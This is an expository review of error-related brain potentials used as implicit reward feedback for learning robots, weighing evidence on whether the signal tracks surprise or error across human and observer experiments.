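# Error-related brain potentials as feedback for learning agents: responses to surprise and responses to error

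## What error-related potentials are and why they are used as feedback

Error-related potentials (ErrPs) are brief changes in the brain's electrical activity that appear when a person notices a mistake, whether their own, another person's or a machine's. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the response within a second, and some engineers use it as feedback to teach machines. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) had volunteers in electrode caps watch a robot arm two metres away. The arm pointed at one of thirteen positions on a transparent panel between them. The volunteer knew the target position, which the arm's controller did not know. Moving away from the target was an error. After each move, a computer classified the next 800 milliseconds of brain recording, and the controller received a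 reward of −1 if the recording was classified as a response to an error and +1 if it was not. Over a run of 100 moves, the arm got better at finding the target without the volunteer having to press or say anything.

Iturrate and colleagues write that ErrPs arise when actions "do not match users' expectations" and also when the user considers an action wrong for the goal. Ren, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification*, combine the two by defining ErrPs as responses to perceived wrongdoing or to unexpected events. The distinction matters when users have come to expect a machine's faults, or when a machine does something good that nobody foresaw. It hardly mattered for the recordings that trained the arm's classifier, because only one move in five went the wrong way and the wrong moves were also the unexpected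 ones. Training an agent on the signal would encourage it to be predictable if the signal reflects surprise, and to be good at the task if the signal reflects error. Which of these it reflects may well differ between parts of the response, so the parts need names.

### From a scalp recording to a component

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltage at the scalp. The recording mixes many brain processes with eye movements, muscle activity and electrical interference, so the response to a single event is hard to see. Researchers therefore mark the moment of each event (a key press, a message on a screen, the start of a robot's movement), cut out the stretch of recording around each mark, and average the aligned stretches. Activity with no fixed timing relative to the event tends to cancel. If the response has the same shape every time and the background varies independently from one stretch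 to the next, the remaining background shrinks with the square root of the number of stretches, so a hundred repetitions reduce it to a tenth. The resulting curve is the event-related potential. Holroyd and Coles (2002) note that the brain's response to errors shows up best in such an average.

To isolate the activity specific to errors, researchers usually average error trials and correct trials separately and subtract one average from the other. A peak or trough in an averaged response is loosely called a component, and is generally named for its polarity, timing and place on the scalp. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2022), in *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, point out that one peak can be the sum of several brain processes that overlap in time, and would reserve the term for activity with a single identifiable source.

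They also worry about the subtraction. Correct responses produce a negative wave too, smaller than the one after errors but at about the same time. Subtracting removes the irrelevant wave if the two come from different processes, but the difference curve can be badly misleading if both come from one process at different strengths: in some patients with schizophrenia the waves are equally large, so the subtraction gives a flat line even though the process is active on both kinds of trial.

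### From slips of the finger to errors by machines

Psychologists had studied how people catch their own mistakes since the 1960s. Research on the brain's electrical response to mistakes grew from around 1990, when Falkenstein and colleagues recorded people making errors in fast reaction tasks. Gehring, Goss and colleagues soon did the same in *A Neural Mechanism System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1993). In the flanker task, a common example, a person presses a key for the middle letter of a row such as SHS and tries to ignore its neighbours. Wrong presses produce a negative deflection called the error-related negativity (ERN) over the front and middle of the scalp. It begins at about the time of the press and peaks roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds later. Gehring and colleagues found that it was larger when people tried to be accurate and smaller when the instructions stressed speed.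 The signal is small. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, the voltage in the ERN's time window averaged about −6.8 microvolts after participants' own errors and 3.2 microvolts after their correct responses.

A slower positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), usually follows over the centre and back of the scalp, some 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, link it to awareness of the error but call its function unclear. People can apparently be aware of an error without showing an ERN, as the title of *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* states.

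*Metacognition in human decision-making* mentions evidence that the Pe is a variant of the P3, or P300, a positive wave that rare and relevant events evoke from about 300 milliseconds onwards. Responses to feedback and to other people's errors often end in a positive wave of the P3 family over the back of the scalp, called the late positive component. It grows as events become rarer, so a rare event can evoke a large response even if it is not an error.

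Sometimes people cannot tell that they have made an error until they get the result. Miltner and colleagues asked volunteers to press a button when they thought one second had passed, and then told them whether they had come close enough. Feedback that they had missed produced a negative deflection about 250 milliseconds later, again over the front and middle of the scalp. This deflection is called the feedback-related negativity (FRN).

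Watching someone else make an error evokes a similar response, called the observer ERN (oERN), though its timing and shape suggest it could equally be related to the FRN. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* credits Miltner's group with first recording it and reports that it usually peaks 230 to 250 milliseconds after the observed error, or 135 to 150 milliseconds in some tasks where the person being watched must either press a key or hold back. An observer error positivity (oPe) sometimes follows. *Beyond passive observation* places it near 600 milliseconds and describes both observer components as smaller and later than those after a person's own errors.

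Research on ErrPs in response to machines began around 2000, when Schalk and colleagues had four people steer a cursor with their brain activity and found an ErrP at the end of trials that went wrong. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews the decade that followed. In some experiments, the person gives a command and the machine misreads it. In others, the person only judges a cursor that moves by itself, and the response tends to be smaller. In the misread-command experiments, the error-minus-correct curve had a positive peak near 200 milliseconds, a larger negative one near 250 and a still larger positive one near 320. With the robot arm and its simpler predecessors, Iturrate and colleagues found the prominent peaks at about 300 milliseconds (positive) and 500 milliseconds (negative).

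So the names from psychology fit machine errors only roughly. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to list which components to expect from each type of error but could not, since even similar tasks gave different peaks. Engineers call the whole response an ErrP and decode it without asking which process produced which part. That is reasonable for detecting errors in a given task, but it leaves open whether a decoder relies on something like the oERN or on a late positivity that any rare event would evoke. The technique also remains a laboratory one. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) found thirteen articles on its use in human-robot collaboration, none from outside the laboratory.

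### Agents, policies and rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step, it takes an action in its current state and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and it learns by changing this policy to collect more reward in the long run. For the robot arm, a state is one of the thirteen positions, an action is a move left, right, up or down, and the reward is the +1 or −1 derived from the volunteer's brain signals.

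Later rewards usually count for less. Iturrate and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.4, which makes the quantity to maximise

*R* = *r*₁ + 0.4 *r*₂ + 0.16 *r*₃ + …

The controller used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from action *a* in state *s*. With their learning rate of 0.1, the standard update after each move is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.1 × [*r* + 0.4 × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

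where *s*′ is the new state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. All estimates start at zero, so a first penalised move drops from 0 to −0.1 and becomes less attractive than its untried alternatives. The controller mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, in case it has missed something better. Nothing in this arithmetic mentions the target. The reward is all that the agent ever learns about what the person wants.

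Someone has to supply that reward, and it is often hard to write as a formula. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, give the example of a gripper whose touch sensors can confirm that it is holding an object but may not show whether the grip is stable. A formula written for one task may also need rewriting for a slightly different one. A person could watch and judge each action instead, but Kim and colleagues consider constant explicit feedback very demanding and tiresome. *Evaluating robotic actions* raises the same difficulty for surgical robots, because the physicians qualified to label their movements have little time.

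An involuntary signal seems to avoid this problem. It is implicit feedback, which is information about the agent's behaviour that comes from a person's reactions without deliberate judgement. The person needs no training to produce it, and Iturrate and colleagues needed 25 minutes on average to fit a decoder to each volunteer. It might even capture impressions that are hard to put into words, such as a sense that a robot moves strangely. The person must still pay attention, however. Chavarriaga and colleagues warn against treating the user as passive, because the response varies with engagement in the task.

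The drawback of removing deliberation is that the person has much less chance to reconsider. Someone with a button can take a moment to decide that a startling move was a good one and press "correct", but an automatic response occurs within the first second, so the agent's feedback reflects whatever the brain reacted to.

### Surprising, wrong to the observer, and wrong

An action may surprise the person watching it. It may also be wrong from that person's point of view because it conflicts with the goal or rule they have in mind. And it may be wrong by the standard that ought to apply, whatever the person expected or believes. This report calls this third case normative wrongness.

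Surprise has a convenient measure. If the observer gave an event the probability *p* before it happened, its surprise in bits is

*S* = −log₂ *p*

An event with a probability of 0.9 carries −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, one with a probability of 0.5 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.1 carries 3.32 bits, about 22 times as much as the first. The formula depends only on how probable the event is, not on whether it is good or bad. A robot that finds a clever shortcut can therefore score as high as one that drops a cup. A dictation program that misspells the same surname every morning barely surprises its user any more, but the user still considers the spelling wrong.

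How far an observer's judgement of error departs from the correct standard depends on the application. A prosthetic arm is meant to do what its owner wants, so the owner's judgement is close to the correct standard. Kim and colleagues go further and suggest that in direct interaction with a robot, the subjective sense of correctness may matter more than formal correctness. In surgery, by contrast, a trainee might mistake an unfamiliar but sound movement for an error, or approve one that harms the patient, and even a perfect readout of the trainee's judgement would give the wrong feedback in both cases.

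In ordinary experiments it is hard even to tell surprise from error, because errors are rare. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* describes training recordings in which people watched 80 correct and 10 wrong robot actions per set. If the observers came to expect a correct action each time, the 90 actions fall into the four possible cases like this:

| | Expected by the observer | Unexpected by the observer |
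|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 80 actions: the robot obeys, as usual | Almost none: an unreliable robot gets it right for once |
| **Wrong** | Almost none: a familiar fault recurs | 10 actions: a usually reliable robot slips |

Based on how often they occur, correct actions carry about 0.17 bits of surprise and wrong ones 3.17. A decoder that separates right from wrong actions in these recordings therefore also separates common from rare ones, and a high accuracy score cannot show which difference it uses. Other experiments deliberately include more errors. Achanccaray and colleagues give 20 to 35 per cent as the usual range for robots. At 35 per cent, wrong actions are still more surprising than correct ones, at 1.51 bits against 0.62. Vidal and colleagues raise the same problem for people's own errors, where theories based on how bad an error is and theories based on how unexpected it is can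 fit much of the same data.

One remedy is to make errors about as common as correct actions. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite two cursor experiments with error rates of 50 and 40 per cent, which produced ErrPs similar to the usual ones but lower in amplitude. They conclude that frequency affects the response but cannot explain it alone. That conclusion seems right, but the experiments are weaker evidence about surprise, because *p* in the formula is the observer's own probability for this particular movement and need not match the error rate over the session. In the 50 per cent experiment, people pressed a key to send the cursor one way and sometimes saw it go the other. Someone who has just pressed "left" may still expect the cursor to go left, however often it has gone the wrong way before.

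## Theories of the signal, and tests with feedback on people's own actions

Both leading theories explain the signal mainly as a response to violated expectations, not to error as such. Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002 that the brain responds when an outcome is worse than expected. Alexander and Brown proposed in 2011 that part of the frontal cortex responds when a predicted event fails to occur, whether the event was good or bad. An ordinary slip fits both descriptions, because a competent person expects to succeed and wants to. The theories make different predictions only in unusual cases, such as an unexpected success or a punishment that never arrives.

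### Two computations

Holroyd and Coles started from the behaviour of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These cells briefly fire faster when events are better than expected and slower when they are worse. On the theory, a dip in dopamine reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and produces the ERN or the FRN at the scalp. The quantity behind it is the signed prediction error,

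δ = *r* − *V*

where *r* is the value of the outcome and *V* is the value the person expected. After each outcome, the expectation moves part of the way towards what happened:

*V* ← *V* + αδ

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The square bracket in the robot arm's update rule contains the same kind of error, with an extra term for future reward. On this theory, then, the volunteer's brain was doing roughly the same calculation as the arm's controller. That makes the ErrP an odd thing to use as a reward, because a reward is supposed to be *r*, and the signal would reflect *r* minus what the person expected.

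The term for future reward also explains why there is both an ERN and an FRN. It makes a prediction error occur as soon as expected reward changes. As people learn, this error moves from the reward itself to the earliest cue that predicts it, a shift that *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) examines in scalp recordings. In a flanker task, people usually know which key they should have pressed, so expected reward drops when they press the wrong one, and an ERN follows. When they have to guess how long a second lasts, expected reward doesn't change until the feedback, and they show an FRN instead.

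Alexander and Brown's predicted response-outcome (PRO) model has no single expected value. It contains a separate prediction *P*ᵢ for each possible event *i*, which is roughly the probability of that event. *E*ᵢ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The signal, which they call negative surprise, is the sum of the shortfalls:

ω = Σᵢ max(0, *P*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ)

An event that occurs adds nothing to ω, because its prediction cannot be greater than 1, so the whole signal comes from predicted events that did not happen. *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* (Alexander and Brown, 2014) applies the same equations to any noticeable event, including those that do not follow from an action.

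If a person expects a reward worth 1 with a probability of 0.8, then *V* = 0.8. If the reward arrives, δ = 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. If it does not, δ = 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The PRO model treats "reward" and "no reward" as two events, with predictions of 0.8 and 0.2. If the reward arrives, the missing event is "no reward" and ω = 0.2. If it does not, the missing event is "reward" and ω = 0.8. The table also includes the case in which the reward has a probability of 0.2, and lists the surprise of each outcome in bits.

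| Probability of reward | Outcome | Surprise | δ | ω, if "no reward" counts as an event | ω, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Delivered | 0.32 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Withheld | 2.32 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | Delivered | 2.32 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Withheld | 0.32 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The theories predict a large response when a likely reward is withheld, but they differ on what happens when an unlikely reward arrives. For Holroyd and Coles, this is the best possible outcome and should push the voltage in the opposite direction from a failure. For Alexander and Brown, the unlikely reward should evoke the same response as an unexpected failure, if "no reward" counts as an event.

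The last column shows that the PRO prediction depends on what counts as an event. When Alexander and Brown simulated the flanker task, they treated "correct" and "error" as separate events, as in the fifth column. They also simulated a stimulus that repeats every 300 milliseconds and is then left out once. In that simulation, the gap counts only as the absence of an event, so the signal responds to omissions but does not respond to unexpected events. This choice of what to count matters a good deal for the experiments with electric shocks.

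Neither formula contains a standard of correctness. If the same failure keeps happening, *V* falls and each failure produces a smaller prediction error. Starting from *V* = 0.8 with a learning rate of 0.3, five failures in a row give δ values of −0.80, −0.56, −0.39, −0.27 and −0.19. The PRO signal also shrinks as the prediction of success weakens. So even the theory that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones implies that people's responses to a familiar fault will fade.

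### Money and electric shock

It is hard to separate the theories using money alone, because the good outcome is usually the one in which the person receives something. With pain, good feedback means that nothing will happen.

In *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors* (Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy, 2013), a stimulus announced a gain of money or no gain in one condition, and a shock to the finger or no shock in the other. Participants made no choices. The voltage was more positive after news of money than after news of no money, which is the usual FRN. It was also more positive after news of a shock than after news of no shock, and the two effects had similar timing and shape. The response therefore seemed to depend on whether an event was coming, not on whether people would want it. Talmi and colleagues concluded that the FRN reflects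 an error in predicting events that matter to the person, good or bad.

This result matches the prediction in the last column of the table. If a shock worth −1 has a probability of 0.5, then *V* = −0.5, and the signed error is −0.5 when the shock comes and +0.5 when it does not. On the reinforcement-learning theory, the shock should therefore produce the negative deflection. In the PRO model with "shock" as the only event, ω is 0 when the shock comes and 0.5 when it does not, so the omission should produce the deflection. If "no shock" also counts as an event, ω is 0.5 for both outcomes and the signal should not differ between them. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, found the omission pattern with losses too, with a more negative FRN when a loss did not arrive than when it did. They suggest that the FRN reflects whether an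 outcome is more or less than expected, not whether it is better or worse.

Heydari (2015), in *Feedback Related Negativity*, obtained the opposite result with money and shocks. Talmi hosted the experiment in Manchester and Holroyd supervised the thesis, so both sides of the dispute were involved. Thirty volunteers turned left or right in a virtual T-shaped maze and then saw a picture of a fruit that showed the outcome. The outcome was 10 pence or nothing in 80 trials, and a shock or no shock in another 80. The volunteers had set the shock themselves to a level they rated 7 out of 10.

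News of money evoked the usual positive response. In the shock condition, news of *no* shock evoked the more positive response, as the reinforcement-learning theory predicts. In a 2016 article, Heydari and Holroyd reported the same pattern from a T-maze with money and shocks. However, the response in the shock condition came later than the response to money. Heydari describes it as an apparently delayed version of the same component, which is plausible but takes some interpretation.

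Unlike Talmi's task, the maze also had volunteers make choices, presented avoiding a shock as a goal, and gave only four kinds of feedback. Talmi's design combined the size, probability, type and delivery of outcomes into 16 averages, and Heydari suggests that this complexity may have obscured the usual response. The two experiments alone cannot show which of these differences reversed the result.

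### Choosing an outcome and merely receiving it

Stewardson and Sambrook, in *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials*, noticed that all the experiments of this kind differed according to whether people made choices. In four of them, including Talmi's, people merely received the outcomes, and the FRN reversed for unpleasant ones such as shocks, bursts of noise or bitter tastes. Two other experiments with pain, including the T-maze, had people make choices and found no reversal.

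They explain this as two overlapping brain responses. An early, weak one marks the arrival of anything that matters, in any setting. A stronger one follows the signed prediction error and appears mainly when people are choosing, since signed errors are useful for correcting choices. The two push the voltage in the same direction with money but in opposite directions with punishment, so with punishment the combined response should come late when people choose and reverse when they do not.

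Stewardson and Sambrook tested this on 45 people, who each did four versions of one task. In some versions a symbol showed whether they had won 2 pence, and in others whether they would hear a burst of unpleasant white noise. In the active versions people first pressed one of two keys, one of which brought the better symbol 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. In the passive versions the better symbol appeared 55 per cent of the time whatever they did. To keep people attentive, the computer occasionally asked which symbol they had just seen and fined them 10 pence if they did not know.

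In the active versions, where people chose, bad news evoked a negative deflection at 210 to 270 milliseconds for money and 270 to 320 for noise. So the response depended on whether the outcome was welcome, and it came later for noise, as predicted. In the passive versions, money evoked an FRN at 220 to 260 milliseconds, but noise evoked no significant FRN.

This is decent evidence that agency matters, but it only partly supports the explanation. The passive response to noise should have reversed, but it only differed from the passive response to money (*p* = 0.013). For money, choosing made no detectable difference to the size of the FRN, so the whole effect of agency comes from the noise condition. Stewardson and Sambrook suggest that a weak signed response survives in passive settings and cancels the reversal, but they accept that the earlier passive experiments should then have shown the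 same cancellation. They also excluded 11 of the 64 people recruited because those people had not learned to prefer the better key.

Other work also links the FRN to people's own actions. Heydari cites a meta-analysis by Sambrook and Goslin (2015), which sorted experiments by how much control people had over the outcome and found the largest responses where people had the most control. Holroyd and Coles's theory ties the FRN to errors that coincide with activity in the brain's motor controllers, which would make it a signal for learning what to do. Stewardson and Sambrook add that the FRN largely disappears when a delay separates the action from its outcome.

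A person watching a robot is passive in that nothing they do causes the outcome. If Stewardson and Sambrook are right, a recording from that person should contain less of the response that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and proportionately more of the response to anything important. The comparison is inexact because the passive volunteers saw symbols that no action had produced, whereas someone watching a robot sees an action and usually has a goal that the action can help or hinder.

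Learning from someone else's choices is a closer match. In *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, Vahedi, Bahic and colleagues (2025) studied 27 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 29 with social anxiety disorder and 27 with neither. Participants learned which Japanese-style characters led to wins more often, in one session by choosing and in another by watching an earlier participant's choices. A win added 20 points and a loss took away 10. In the watching session, participants were told that the other person was collecting points for both of them. Compared with the healthy group, the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder showed a larger difference between their brain responses to wins and losses when choosing than when watching. This effect came from their responses to wins.

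Vahedi and colleagues' method of estimating expectation is useful beyond the clinical question. They fitted a learning model to each person's choices and used it to estimate how unexpected each outcome was for that person at that moment, whereas the 50 per cent cursor experiment relied on the session's overall error rate. They then tested whether the FRN depends on the size of the prediction error, on whether the outcome was a win or a loss, and on the interaction between the two. If the FRN reflects only surprise, the size of the error should have the same effect on it after wins and losses, but if it reflects a signed error, that effect should differ.

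They also cite an earlier experiment by Burnside and colleagues, in which the FRN tracked prediction errors for people's own outcomes but not for outcomes they watched. If that holds generally, an observer's FRN reflects neither kind of prediction error, and a decoder would have to get any information about the observer's expectations from other components.

### The size of the error, and overlapping responses

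To count as a signed prediction error, a response must do more than separate wins from losses. Its voltage should also depend on how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, and it must not move in the same direction in both cases.

Overlap between processes makes this hard to check. If one process added δ microvolts to the recording and another added the absolute value of δ, they would sum to 2δ for good outcomes and cancel for bad ones. The recording would then show no sensitivity to the size of a bad surprise, even though both processes varied with it.

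In *Principal Components Analysis of Reward Prediction Errors in a Reinforcement Learning Task*, Sambrook and Goslin (2016) tried to separate the overlapping responses. Their 87 participants each completed about 1,800 or 1,900 trials, pressing one of two keys. Participants believed that one key was slightly better, but the experimenters had fixed the outcomes in advance. For 45 people the outcome was a number from 23 to 82, and the size of the prediction error depended on the number. For the other 42 it was a one or a six, and the error depended on whether the chance of a six was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Half the blocks were about winning money and half about not losing it, so a high number was good in one half and bad in the other.

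Sambrook and Goslin correlated the voltage at each moment with the size of the prediction error. They then used principal components analysis, which splits a waveform into parts, each made up of time points whose voltages vary together. One part, which peaked at about 330 milliseconds and resembled the FRN in timing and location, grew with the size of positive errors. It did not respond to the size of negative errors, and no other part did so as a signed signal would. Over most of the 700 milliseconds after feedback, larger errors in either direction made the voltage more positive, as expected of a signal that tracks unsigned prediction error.

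This result makes the signal less useful for teaching a machine, because it would distinguish small pleasant surprises from large ones but hardly distinguish small disappointments from large ones. It also suggests that the name "feedback-related negativity" (FRN) is misleading. Many researchers now call it the reward positivity because they think the difference between good and bad feedback comes mostly from an additional positive wave after good feedback.

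In *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) ran an experiment very similar to the worked example in the table. Thirty-two volunteers watched lights start to move round a circle and then stop, and pressed a button when they thought the lights would have completed the circuit, one second after starting. The computer kept adjusting how accurate their timing had to be, so that they won about 83 per cent of the time in easy blocks and 18 per cent in hard ones. A win in a hard block was therefore about as surprising as a loss in an easy one. The researchers used each person's record to estimate their chance of winning on every trial, then calculated the prediction error from that estimate.

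With wins and losses analysed together, the results seemed to favour Holroyd and Coles's theory. The strongest effect was at 216 milliseconds over the front of the scalp, where the voltage followed the signed error. Effects of surprise came later. At 308 milliseconds the voltage over the back of the scalp grew with the unsigned error, and at 380 milliseconds a positive response over the front was larger for less probable outcomes.

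Hoy and colleagues analysed wins and losses separately and found two effects in place of the single signed one. After losses, larger errors made the voltage at 216 milliseconds more negative over the front of the scalp. After wins, larger errors made the voltage more positive, but this effect built up slowly, peaked at 312 milliseconds and was strongest further back. The two effects also differed in frequency. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the apparent signed response is an overlap of two unsigned responses, one prominent after losses and the other after wins.

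The case for two processes is good, but the word "unsigned" is harder to justify from this analysis. Every prediction error among losses is negative, so its size and its signed value contain the same information, and regression cannot show which one the brain is tracking. A process that appears mainly after losses, and grows with how bad they are, is sensitive to good and bad in the ordinary sense. For the unsigned account, Hoy and colleagues rely on other experiments, in which surprising rewards evoked an FRN when the rewards gave people a reason to change strategy. The distinction may not matter much for a decoder, which receives the summed voltage and could find signed information in it whether one process or two produced it.

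Their experiment also gave neutral feedback on 12 per cent of trials, with no change in points and no information about timing. Neutral feedback was a disappointment in easy blocks, where people usually won, and a relief in hard ones. The FRN came earlier after neutral feedback in easy blocks than in hard ones, just as it came earlier after losses than after wins. Yet when Hoy and colleagues asked people afterwards what neutral feedback meant, their answers did not differ between easy and hard blocks. Implicit feedback can therefore depend on an expectation that does not show up in the same person's considered judgement.

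Simpler experiments often find that value and expectation both affect the FRN. *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* found that the FRN was larger after "wrong" than after "correct", and also larger when the feedback was unexpected, though the effect of expectation was clearly weaker. However, that study measured the FRN from peak to peak. When Hoy and colleagues used this common method on their own data, the effects of surprise did not replicate between their two groups of volunteers.

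Alongside voltage, many researchers analyse frontal theta, a rhythm of about 4 to 8 cycles per second in the same region. Sambrook and Goslin found only unsigned responses in this band. Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, also argue that theta and the FRN process outcomes differently. A decoder that uses rhythms might therefore depend more on surprise than one that uses the voltage at 330 milliseconds, even with the same electrodes and the same person.

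None of this shows that the FRN is a response to choosing wrongly. Sambrook and Goslin cite an experiment by Gehring and Willoughby (2002) in which people learned the result of their gamble and what the alternative would have brought at the same time. A loss evoked the negative deflection even when the alternative would have been worse, which means the person had made the better choice.

### Errors in people's own responses

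Expectation also affects the ERN, which might seem a better candidate for a response to error as such because it follows a mistake that the person can recognise without being told. Vidal and colleagues describe an experiment in which 80 per cent of trials called for a response with one hand and 20 per cent with the other. When the task called for the rarely used hand, the small negative wave after correct responses became much larger and the wave after errors slightly smaller. The remaining difference between them was no longer significant.

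The PRO model predicts this pattern. People expected to use the usual hand, so a correct response with the other hand was unexpected, and mistakenly pressing with the usual hand was presumably less surprising. Holroyd and Coles's theory does not allow for an ERN after correct responses, so it can explain the result only if the wave after those responses comes from a different process. Vidal and colleagues reviewed whether it does.

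Wessel and colleagues (2012) compared people's errors with novel events that were not errors. They argue that a common system in the medial frontal cortex processes both. Alexander and Brown cite this work among the evidence that the region responds to novelty. Wessel and colleagues' work counts against the idea that the ERN comes from a system reserved for errors, but it does not show that the system responds to errors only because they are surprising, since the same region could respond to errors and novelty for different reasons.

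Maier and colleagues (2016) report evidence that is harder to explain by surprise. They compared different types of error and found that an error's significance predicted the size of the ERN, while its expectancy did not. This agrees with the earlier finding by Gehring and colleagues that the ERN is larger when people are trying to be accurate. Surprise could also explain that earlier finding, because people who try to be accurate make fewer errors, so each one is more surprising. Maier and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating significance and expectancy separately.

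Their result is a problem for the PRO model, which takes no account of how bad an event is. It also only partly supports Holroyd and Coles's theory. In that theory, a more serious error lowers *r* and makes δ more negative, which fits the result, but expecting an error should lower *V* and make the response smaller, which does not fit. The 80/20 experiment did find an effect of expectation, but there people's expectations were about which hand they would need to use, not about a type of error. The two findings may therefore be compatible, and the ERN could still reflect how much an error matters to the person.

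*Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (2023) describes the evidence linking the ERN to dopamine as mixed, with some studies supporting a connection and others finding no clear one. Vahedi and colleagues add that changes in dopamine may be too slow to produce such rapid responses. The formula could still be right even if something other than dopamine carries the error to the cortex.

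### What each theory can still claim

The evidence best supports Holroyd and Coles's theory when people make choices and the outcome follows promptly. In those conditions, news of a punishment evokes the same sort of negative deflection as news of a missed reward, which an account based only on whether events occur cannot explain. Holroyd and Coles originally made the stronger claim that a single signal is graded across the whole range of outcomes, from much worse to much better than expected. Sambrook and Goslin found grading only for outcomes that were better than expected, and Hoy and colleagues found two responses where Holroyd and Coles had proposed one.

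The PRO model does better in passive settings and for correct responses that people did not expect. It also fits more easily with the widespread effects of unsigned error later in the recording. It fits poorly with the active experiments using shock and noise, where the response depended on whether the news was good. The model is also harder to refute because, depending on what counts as an event, it can predict a response to every surprise or only to omissions.

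Whether surprise or error better describes the response may depend on the person's aim. Stewardson and Sambrook describe an experiment from 2020 in which telling people to focus on predicting outcomes accurately reversed the FRN for monetary losses, and telling them to focus on reward restored it. Hoy and colleagues favour a related idea, that the early frontal response occurs when feedback shows that a person needs to change their behaviour. In their timing task, people had to adjust after a loss but not after a win. In other tasks, an unexpected reward can be the reason to change.

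Both ideas make it hard to predict the response of someone who only watches a machine, because they have no behaviour of their own to adjust and their aim depends on what the experimenter has asked them to do. The most direct test of both formulas would be an error that the observer fully expects. Then *V* equals *r* and no predicted event is missing, so δ and ω are both zero, and any remaining response would have to come from something other than a violated expectation.

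## Experiments that separate unexpected from incorrect actions of other people

Errors that an observer fully expects are hard to arrange, because people usually get simple tasks right. In early experiments on observed errors, mistakes were rare. In *Modulation of activity in medial frontal and motor cortices during error observation*, van Schie, Mars and colleagues (2004) found that activity in the medial frontal cortex depended on whether another person's response was correct. They took this to mean that people monitor others' actions in much the same way as their own. But wrong responses were also less common than correct ones in their task, so the activity might just as well have reflected surprise.

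Experimenters have tried to separate surprise from error either by giving the observer a reason to expect an error or by making errors so common that correct actions are rare. Experiments of the first kind mostly suggest that the observer's brain responds to surprise, while the main experiment of the second kind suggests that it responds to error itself.

### The two-shell game

Kobza and Bellebaum (2013), in *Mediofrontal event‐related potentials following observed actions reflect an action prediction error*, gave observers a reason to expect errors by having them watch the two-shell game. A ball goes under one of two shells, the shells change places a few times, and a player points a joystick at the shell he thinks hides the ball. The observers watch from above and can always see the ball, so they know at once whether the player chose correctly.

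In some trials the ball also switches shells during one of the moves. Observers have learned that the player can hardly ever see this trick, so they should expect a tricked player to point at the empty shell. If he points at the shell with the ball, he is right only by accident. The player is fictional and a computer generates his choices, although a later version of the game gave him a name and a photograph.

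| Trial | Player points at | Actual result | In the player's eyes | To the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trick | The ball | Right | Right | Expected |
| No trick | The empty shell | Wrong | Wrong | Unexpected |
| Trick | The ball | Right | Wrong | Unexpected |
| Trick | The empty shell | Wrong | Right | Expected |

The player chose correctly in half the trials of each kind, so neither correct choices nor errors were rare. The observers' expectations depended on what they thought the player knew.

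Kobza and Bellebaum recorded EEG from 16 observers. A negative component over the front and middle of the scalp, in the time window of the oERN, was larger after unexpected choices than after expected ones, whether or not the choice was correct. When the player had fallen for the trick, the negativity was larger after the choice that found the ball. A decoder that relied on this component would therefore have classified this correct choice as an error.

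The paper calls the effect an action prediction error and leaves open whether it is a property of the oERN or a separate component. Its sample of sixteen people is large enough to detect a sizeable effect of expectation but too small to rule out a modest effect of accuracy.

### An error in the player's eyes

The last two columns of the table always match, because every choice that surprises the observer is also a mistake given what the player believes. A player who thinks the ball is on the left but points right has made a mistake, even if the ball is actually on the right. An observer who takes the player's perspective might register that mistake. The brain response would then be a response to error, with error defined by what the player believed. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, call this vicarious error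 processing. If people respond to machines in this way, a machine that competently pursued the wrong goal might evoke no error response.

A result in *The role of trait empathy in the processing of observed actions* (Bellebaum, Ghio and colleagues, 2020) seems to support this reading. Observers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire showed an especially large negativity after choices that were wrong from the player's point of view. Bellebaum and colleagues preferred another explanation, that empathy helps people predict what the player will do.

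However, the more empathetic observers in that experiment did not report stronger expectations. Albrecht and Bellebaum attribute this to the reported expectations varying little from person to person, which would make any link with empathy hard to detect. That may be right, but it means the result fits vicarious error at least as well as it fits expectation.

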